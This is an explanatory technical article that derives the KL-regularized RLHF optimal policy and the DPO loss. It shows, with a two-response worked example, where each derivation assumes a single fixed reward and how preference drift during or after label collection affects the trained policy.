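# How the KL-regularized RLHF optimum and direct preference optimization depend on a fixed reward

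## The training methods, the dates involved and the running example

Preference training is the stage in building a language model at which people compare the model's answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of the longer process that follows a model's initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this process into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which includes RLHF and related methods; and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. People's preferences may change over time, unlike the correct answer to a sum.

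Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the standard methods model what people want with a single reward function that stays the same. When preferences change, the algorithms still return a model, but it takes some algebra to find out whose preferences that model fits.

### Policies, labels and rewards

A *prompt*, x, is the text a user sends, and a *response*, y, is the text the model returns. The *policy*, π(y|x), is the probability the model assigns to each possible response given the prompt, and the model draws a response at random according to these probabilities. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training, and that training penalizes the new policy for departing from it.

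A *preference label* records that a labeller preferred one response to another for a given prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) represents each label as a triple of prompt, preferred response and dispreferred response. The triple does not include a score, a reason or a date.

To get from such labels to something an algorithm can maximize, one needs a *reward*, r(x,y), a number for how good response y is to prompt x. Nobody observes this number. The usual link between the hidden reward and the visible labels is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that someone prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

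σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. As the gap grows further, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Negative gaps mirror positive ones, so a gap of −2 gives 12%.

In this model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the absolute level of a reward can't be inferred from labels. The model also predicts that people will sometimes disagree. With a gap of 2, about 12% of labels should favour the response with the lower reward, so the size of the gap can be estimated from how often people choose each response.

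A *reward model* is an estimate of r fitted to labels. In practice it is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under the model by minimizing the average of −log σ(gap) over the dataset, where each gap is the model's output for the preferred response minus its output for the dispreferred one.

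The remaining piece is a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of π from π_ref, for one prompt, is the sum over responses of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives each of them probability 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

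If the two policies agree, the divergence is zero. A policy that always gave the first response would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.693, the maximum when the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. Swapping the two policies in this example changes the divergence to 0.511. RLHF uses the order in the calculation above, which averages over the trained policy's responses.

### The RLHF pipeline

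The RLHF pipeline has three stages, and the standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe its training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The resulting model becomes the reference policy.

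In the second stage, Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were far more labels than prompts. Because the labels determine only the differences between rewards, the team had to choose a zero point. They shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

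The third stage is policy optimization. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximize is the *KL-regularized objective*:

expected reward − β · KL divergence of π from π_ref.

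The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was fitted on, and because an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

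No human judges the outputs in this third stage. InstructGPT's third stage used about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, so any information about people's preferences that training used at that point came through the reward model, which reflects only the labels collected before it was fitted. A developer can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

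Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the labels, with a loss that uses the policy's probabilities relative to the reference policy's in place of the reward.

### Three dates

A preference-trained model has at least three dates: when people gave the labels, when the developer trained the model, and when people use it. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) number the label dates from 1 to T−1 and write T for the present, when they evaluate the trained policy. The reward needs a date too, so r_t is the reward behind the labels that people give at date t. They suggest that r_t might change because new information comes out, a different population answers the questions, or social influence shifts tastes.

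The training date is the easiest of the three dates to overrate. A developer who trains a model this week on labels from two years ago fits it to the preferences people expressed then. The new run may use a better starting model and more recent prompts, but it adds no new information about what people want.

*Preference drift*, a change over time in the reward behind the labels, can therefore happen during the collection period or after it. If it happens between the first label and the last, the dataset mixes comparisons that came from different rewards, and a developer who has kept only the triples cannot distinguish the early comparisons from the late ones. If it happens after the last label, the dataset may be consistent but out of date. A long-lived dataset can easily have both problems. The distinction matters because weighting recent labels more heavily may help with drift during collection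 but cannot correct for a change that came after every label.

InstructGPT is a documented case of the first kind, at least as far as the labellers' task goes. Ouyang and colleagues report that the instructions to labellers "evolved over the course of the project" as the team gave feedback and came to understand better what it wanted to measure. Labellers were therefore answering somewhat different questions early and late in the project, though this may not have changed many of their answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem "annotator drift", lists it among the usual sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

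To measure how judges change, one has to keep the models fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and pick one, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share also rose over time within the same voter identifier, so changes in who voted do not explain all of the increase.

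This is clear drift within a collection period, but a Bradley-Terry label cannot pick up most of it. In 2024, when voters cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). People got harder to satisfy but preferred the same model about as often. A reward model trained only on which response won would have registered little of the change, whereas a training set of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels would have reflected it. The Arena votes are therefore good evidence that judges change but weak evidence that reward gaps do, though Chen and colleagues add that a pooled share can hide opposite movements in individual pairs.

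*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides a small, well-controlled example, from outside language models, of preferences that seem to drift after the last label. The study asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. People departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to one session of each person's choices and tested it on that person's later sessions. For the 153 least stable participants, the error rate rose as the time since the training session increased. The rise was significant for models fitted to the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant (p = 0.06) for the second.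 Inattention alone would raise the error rate but would not make it keep rising over time, so at least part of this increase looks like a real change in preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They made this change knowingly, because the alternative raised design questions they preferred to leave for later. Nobody's values may have changed, but the effect on training is the same as if they had, because the labels reflected one reward and the evaluations used another.

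### The running example

A very small example is enough to show what the methods do with such data. It has one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. A could be a long, thorough answer and B a short one. The reference policy is uniform, so each response has probability 1/2, and β = 1.

The early labellers like A a good deal better: their reward gap, r(x,A) − r(x,B), is +4. For the people who use the model now, the gap is −1. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two gaps into rates of preference:

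- early: σ(4) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4)) = 1 / 1.018 = 0.982
- now: σ(−1) = 1 / (1 + e) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.269

| | Reward gap, A minus B | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early labellers | +4 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Current users | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Almost all the early labellers prefer A. The current users prefer B, but more mildly, and over a quarter of them would still pick A. The numbers are invented, and the reversal is far larger than any in the Arena votes, to make the effects easy to see. The uniform reference policy gives A and B equal probability, so any preference in the trained policy must come from the labels. Setting β to 1 means that each unit of KL divergence subtracts one unit of reward from the objective. If the early labellers' rewards are 4 for A and 0 for B, a policy that gives A nine times in ten has an expected reward of 3.6 and a KL penalty of 0.368, so it scores 3.23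 on the KL-regularized objective. The reference policy scores 2.

Suppose a developer has labels from the early group only, or labels from both groups pooled without their dates. The developer can train a policy on either dataset with RLHF or DPO. Carroll and colleagues ask the hard question of which date's preferences an AI system *ought* to follow. A more mechanical question comes first, namely whether training on such labels optimizes the early labellers' reward, the current users' reward, or some mixture that neither group ever held.

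## Deriving the optimal policy and finding where the reward is held fixed

Before asking whose reward a training run optimizes, it helps to know the best policy for a reward that someone has already chosen. For one prompt x, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where both sums run over every possible response y. The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. An exact formula exists for the policy that makes J as large as possible. Its proof is short enough to go through line by line, looking for the places where the reward has to stay the same.

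### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues give the proof in an appendix. They average J over prompts, but the policy can treat each prompt separately, so one prompt is enough here. To save space, write π(y) for π(y|x) and r(y) for r(x,y). Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they combine into one:

(1) J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this moves the reward inside the logarithm:

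(2) J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't a policy. Dividing them by their sum, the *partition function* Z, turns them into one:

(3) Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The denominator in line (2) is therefore Z · π*(y). Since log Z is the same for every response and the probabilities π(y) add up to one, log Z comes out of the sum:

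(4) J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. (This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1.) So a best policy exists, it is π*, no other policy does as well, and its score is β log Z. With the prompt written back in,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

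Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result and notes that it requires no calculus, only the fact that KL divergences are non-negative. The one technical condition is that Z is finite, which holds whenever the rewards are bounded above. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, takes the more common textbook route of setting the derivative of J to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and then using the strict concavity of J to show that the solution is the only maximum.

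Line (4) also gives the score of every other policy, which falls short of the optimum by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. This matters because a neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that maximizing J over the policies the network can represent means finding the one with the smallest divergence from π*.

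We can check this with the running example, where the early labellers' rewards are 4 for A and 0 for B, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Then Z = ½e⁴ + ½ = 27.8, the highest possible score is log 27.8 = 3.325, and the policy that achieves it, π*, gives A with probability 27.3/27.8 = 98.2%. The policy that gives A nine times in ten scored 3.23, and its divergence from π*, 0.093, equals the gap between its score and the maximum. A policy that always gives A scores 3.307, which is also below the maximum, so even here the optimum includes an occasional B.

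Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

Under the optimal policy, the odds between the two responses are the reference odds times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only this difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes Z but not the policy.

### How β changes the optimum

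The parameter β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. In the example, the price has a large effect on the probability of A:

| β | Probability of A, early reward (gap +4) | Probability of A, current reward (gap −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.005% |

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the optimum returns to the reference policy. As β shrinks, all the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. The formula preserves the reference proportions among responses with equal rewards, so if several responses tie for the highest reward, the probability is split among them in those proportions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this property to study the small-β limit.

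At β = 0, the proof no longer applies, and a policy is optimal if it divides all the probability among the highest-reward responses in any way. If there is only one such response, the policy always produces it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people don't want a language model that can write only one text. They cite studies of translation, summarization and dialogue in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

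β also determines how much the age of preference data matters. A change of d in the reward gap multiplies the optimal odds by exp(d/β). In the example, the gap falls by 5, from +4 to −1, which divides the odds of A by 148 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a drop of half a unit has the same effect. Values this small are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues tried β from 0.05 to 5 in their experiments on generating positive film reviews. So when the penalty is weak, a mild shift in taste that would hardly show up in the labels can change the optimal policy a lot.

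### Reading the formula as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley observe that the formula for π* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, Z as the rescaling constant and π* as the posterior.

To make this literal, we can subtract a constant from the rewards so that the highest is zero. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that a response counts as good. In the example, the early rewards become 0 for A and −4 for B, so the likelihoods are 1 and 0.018. Someone who starts at fifty-fifty and learns only that the response was good should believe it was A with probability 1/1.018, or 98.2%. On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says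 that a weak KL penalty amounts to taking the observation as "absolute truth", while a strong one produces a modest update.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley claim that the main benefit of this view is that it separates choosing the distribution a model should have from getting the model to approximate it. Either step can go wrong without the other. Preference drift is a problem with the choice of distribution. A perfect optimizer given the early labellers' reward would arrive exactly at 98.2%, so better optimization can't help the current users.

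The Bayesian reading also shows how much the reference policy matters. A response with prior probability zero has posterior probability zero, whatever its reward. If the reference policy gives a response one time in a million and all the other responses have equal rewards, that response needs a reward about 13.8β higher than theirs to reach a posterior probability of one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that whole-response probabilities in language models are usually positive but can be "astronomically small". If people come to want a style that the reference model almost never produces, even the exact optimum for a reward that reflects this preference may seldom produce it.

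The analogy has limits. The developer chooses both the reward and β, so the "evidence" is only as good as those choices. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the view offers little help in setting such parameters and doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as expected reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Some developers drop the explicit penalty and stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the formal result covers that case, though it treats such limiting results as only suggestive about practice anyway.

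### Where the formula came from

The exponential form is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman traces its use in control theory to work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier works for the formula. The oldest is a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on robot control, which fitted a policy to sampled actions weighted by their exponentiated rewards. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) built on that method in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and used it to teach simulated characters moves such as a spin kick. They started from a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, so β enters their derivation as the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. In their experiments, they found it simpler to keep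 β constant.

The other two works are about language models. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved a formula that an early RLHF paper from 2019 had mentioned without a derivation. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, treated π* as an implicit target and tested other ways of measuring a model's distance from it. No single measure was best for everything, because each made a different tradeoff between alignment and diversity.

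In a simulated robotics task, a programmer writes the reward as code, and the reward stays fixed until someone edits that code. RLHF uses the same formula but replaces the coded reward with an estimate of what people like.

### Where the proof holds the reward fixed

Line (1) assumes that each response has a single reward, r(y). If people's rewards differ by date, r(y) is undefined until someone picks a date or a rule for combining dates, such as averaging the rewards. The proof holds for the average because it is a single function, but it may be a reward that nobody ever held, and training on pooled labels doesn't generally recover it.

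Line (3) sums exp(r(y)/β) over all the responses to a prompt, so their rewards must all come from the same function. Labels determine only the gaps between rewards, so the current users' gap of −1 fits rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B as well as it fits rewards of 10 and 11. If a developer combined A's early reward of 4 with B's current reward, the gap would be +3 using the first pair and −7 using the second, and both gaps would be meaningless. The proof never sums over different prompts, so it would still hold if their rewards came from different dates.

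The conclusion from line (4) holds only if the reward does not depend on π. If using the model changes what people want, then Z and π* change with the policy, and the policy closest to π* need not have the highest score. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that a policy-dependent reward adds an extra term to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The KL penalty also depends on the policy, but its extra term averages to zero, which is not guaranteed for the term that comes from changes in people's tastes.

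Finally, evaluating the formula requires a known r, which in RLHF is the reward model's estimate. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) states that "the reward model is fixed" during policy optimization, so the proof applies to the frozen model's reward. If people's preferences drift, the theorem still holds for that reward, but the reward may no longer match anyone's preferences.

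More data won't necessarily fix this. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes the optimum for the estimated reward from the optimum for the true reward, and studies how the difference between them shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. For the standard case, it cites a bound inversely proportional to that number. But the true reward in such results is the one that generated the comparisons. Another million labels from the early labellers would estimate their gap of +4 more precisely but would not bring the policy any closer to the current users' optimum.

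### One optimum for each date

Putting a date on the reward gives a formula that holds for every t:

π*_t(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_t(x,y)/β) / Z_t(x).

This is a family of policies, each the unique optimum for its own reward. The mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose, because J has no value until someone specifies a reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses similar notation for a different purpose, writing the optimal policy as a function of a learned reward's parameters.

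For the early labellers, the optimal policy gives A 98.2% of the time. For the current users, with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, Z = ½ + ½e = 1.859, and the probability of A is 0.5/1.859 = 26.9%. These percentages match the shares of people who prefer A in each group, but only because β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the current users would almost never give A, although more than a quarter of them prefer it.

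Comparing the two optimal scores, 3.325 for the early reward and 0.620 for the current one, is meaningless. Adding 10 to both current rewards would raise the second score to 10.620 without changing anyone's preferences or the policy.

### Checkable rewards and preference-based rewards

How much it matters that the reward is held fixed depends on where the reward comes from. Fan notes that RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, have the same objective and differ only in the source of r. *GIFT* (2026) uses the closed form to describe the end point of training on verifiable rewards.

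For math problems, a typical reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, then Z = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), and the optimal policy solves it with probability p·e^(1/β)/Z. With p = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy solves the problem 71% of the time. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that this restricted policy also maximizes accuracy without a KL penalty.

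Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, built a training method that relies on such a reward staying fixed. Since Z is an average over the reference policy's responses, they estimate the optimal score β log Z for each problem before training by sampling eight responses from the reference model. They reuse this stored estimate throughout training and sample one new response per problem at each update. On a set of competition problems, their largest model, with seven billion parameters, trained in 11.0 hours and scored 76.2% on a held-out test, compared with 20.5 hours and 74.4% for PPO.

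The stored scores stay valid because a correct answer remains correct. If the reward changed halfway through training, they could all be wrong. The same calculation could use a frozen model of human preferences, but the result would only reflect preferences from when the labels were collected.

Even here, practice differs from the theorem. Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the stored scores and 0.001 for training, whereas the proof has a single β. In general, nobody can compute Z by summing over all responses, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10^470 possible responses of 100 pieces each. PPO and related methods only approximate the maximum, so the closed form describes the target of training.

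Software agents are an intermediate case. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained an agent to do tasks on websites using the same formula, with an *advantage* in place of the reward. An advantage is an action's value minus the value expected from the current situation. In the one-step case, the optimal advantage is r − β log Z, so the exponent already includes Z and the formula doesn't need to divide by it separately. With this method, the success rate of an open 12-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of 165 web tasks rose from 6.4% to 43.0%.

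In Wang and colleagues' system, a trained model judges whether an agent has completed a web task. A second model rewards progress towards the goal and is updated as the agent improves, so part of the reward changes during training even if no person changes their mind. Adding a progress reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only under strict conditions, which Wang and colleagues relax to get a signal that is easier to learn from.

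When a reward model is fitted to human preferences, there may be no single correct reward for it to estimate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley report that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72% of the time, and they see such diversity as a problem for the idea of a true reward. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, apply the closed form to individual users and find that even one person's preferences vary. One annotator preferred numbered steps in an answer about cooking lasagne and flowing prose in an answer about last-minute revision. Yu and colleagues relate this to a psychological theory that people construct preferences in context rather than retrieve them from a fixed store.

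The lasagne case is a hand-picked illustration, and the formula can handle it because r(x,y) can differ from prompt to prompt. But if context shapes preferences, some of that context will be missing from the prompt, such as what other models now produce or what the user has grown tired of reading. When this missing context changes, the same person can give the opposite label to the same pair of responses, and a reward that depends only on x and y can represent the reversal only as noise.

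## Deriving the DPO loss and finding where it needs the same reward twice

The formula for π* gives the optimal policy for a reward. DPO inverts it to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model lets a developer train the policy directly on labels. The derivation uses the reward twice, as what the policy should maximize and as the source of the labels.

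### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of both sides of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) and solving for the reward gives

(5) r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it gives less often. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call it the "induced reward" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) calls it the "surrogate reward".

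In the running example, the optimal policy for the early labellers gives A 98.2% of the time. A's implicit reward is log(0.982/0.5) = 0.675, and B's is log(0.018/0.5) = −3.325. Adding log Z, which is 3.325, to each recovers the original rewards of 4 and 0.

### Cancelling the partition function

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), so equation (5) looks useless. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Substituting (5) for each response gives

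r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) − β log Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt and have the same reward function, so the two Z terms are equal and cancel. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is therefore

(6) σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

A language model can compute every probability in this expression. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. They then fit it as one would fit a reward model, by making the recorded labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

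(7) −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Lambert's *Lecture 6* implements the core of the DPO loss in four lines of code. Training does not involve generating text. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

In the example, the expression inside σ reduces to log(π(A)/π(B)). The average loss is smallest when σ(log(π(A)/π(B))) equals the share of labels that favour A. With plenty of early labels, that share is 98.2%, so DPO reaches the exact RLHF optimum.

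### The gradient and its weight

Write r̂(x,y) for the implicit reward of the policy at some point in training. For a single label, the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every label has weight ½. The weight then shrinks when the preferred response has the higher implicit reward and grows towards 1 when it has the lower one. Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting is important. An unweighted method they tried on summarization produced long strings of the word "when".

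The weight also determines where training stops. Once the policy gives A 98.2% of the time, a label for A has weight σ(−4) = 0.018 and a label for B has weight 0.982. Among early labels, 98.2% favor A, so the combined push towards A (0.982 × 0.018) equals the combined push towards B (0.018 × 0.982).

If the developer now trains on current users' labels, the pushes are 0.005 towards A and 0.718 towards B, so the policy starts to move quickly. But the weight depends only on the policy and on which response the label favours, so a label favouring B gets a weight of 0.982 whether it reflects a labeller's mistake or a real change of mind.

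### Rewards that labels cannot distinguish

Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as *equivalent* if r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x), where f is any function of the prompt alone. They prove two lemmas about such rewards:

- Lemma 1: equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities, because f(x) drops out of the gap.
- Lemma 2: equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x).

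Their Theorem 1 uses this to show that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward in terms of a policy. If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by (5) it is the implicit reward of π*. Another proposition shows that each class has only one such member. For the early labellers, the reward pairs (4, 0) and (14, 10) belong to the same class, and its DPO member is (0.675, −3.325), for which Z equals 1.

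The theorem is about which rewards a policy can represent, and it doesn't guarantee that a given set of labels will pick out the right one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. With only A and B this can't happen, since their probabilities must add to one. But if there is a third response, C, that no labeller compared with anything, a policy that gives C 1% of the time has the same loss as one that gives it 90% of the time, as long as both keep the odds of A to B at 54.6 to 1.

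Something like this happens in practice. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) study runs in which the preferred and dispreferred responses both become less likely and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. They add a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability, adjusted for length, near its starting value. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by over 20% in relative terms. But the penalty can't supply missing preferences. If people have come to want a style that appears in no labelled pair, the DPO loss contains no direct evidence for it.

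### Where the derivation needs one reward

In equation (5), r is the developer's goal, the reward that π* maximizes, while in the Bradley-Terry model r is the reward that generated the labels. Substituting one into the other assumes that the two rewards are the same or equivalent. If they aren't, the loss still has a minimum, but the policy there is optimal for the labellers' reward. For example, a developer who has only early labels gets the policy that is optimal for the early labellers, even if the goal was to serve current users. The loss falls normally throughout, so the developer can't detect the mismatch from the training curve.

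The film-review experiment in the DPO paper satisfied this assumption by construction, because the same sentiment classifier chose the preferred review in each pair and scored the trained model. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. This is good evidence that DPO optimizes a fixed reward well, but not evidence about how it performs when the reward changes.

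All the labels must also share one reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume a "static dataset of comparisons" sampled from p*, their symbol for the human preference distribution. "Static" most naturally means that the dataset is complete before training starts, which can be true even if the labelers changed their minds halfway through labeling. The stronger assumption is that every comparison is sampled from the same p*, which does not change over time.

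Shirali and colleagues show which step fails when the labels come from several rewards. They consider rewards that differ between types of user, but the same argument applies to rewards that differ between dates. If the goal is to maximize the average reward, the log-ratios of the optimal policy give the average reward gap. The labels, however, reflect the average of σ(gap), which generally differs from σ(average gap). Equation (6) then no longer describes the labels, so DPO trained on pooled labels doesn't generally produce the policy that is optimal for the average reward.

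*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes RLHF as relying on two approximations. The first is that a reward for each response can replace preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model will stay accurate on new responses. DPO avoids the second by dropping the separate reward model, but it keeps the first, which is the one that preference drift could invalidate.

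### Both responses in a pair need the same reward

Cancelling Z(x) also requires the rewards for A and B to come from the same reward function. If A's reward comes from the early labellers and B's from the current users, the gap contains the log-ratios of two different policies plus β log Z_early − β log Z_current, which is 3.325 − 0.620 = 2.705 in the example. This leftover term depends on the arbitrary zero points of the two rewards, so the gap is meaningless.

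A person who compares two responses side by side normally judges both by the same standards, so an ordinary preference label reflects a single reward. But a label built from separate ratings can mix two rewards, as when one user gave A five stars two years ago, another gave B three stars last week, and the dataset records "A preferred to B."

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train directly on single ratings such as a thumbs up or down. With no second rating to subtract, Z(x) stays in the equation. Their method trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate β log Z(x) for each prompt, by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of equation (5). If raters become stricter after rating A but before rating B, one number per prompt can't account for the change, and the policy learns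 a difference in reward between A and B that doesn't match any rater's view. Side-by-side comparisons would have avoided this error.

### Which kinds of drift matter

The two lemmas also apply to one population at two dates. If r_t(x,y) = r_s(x,y) + f(x), people give the same pairwise labels at the same rates at dates s and t, and the same policy is optimal at both. The change may still matter a lot to them, because they could be much less happy with every answer they get. The Chatbot Arena votes showed roughly this pattern.

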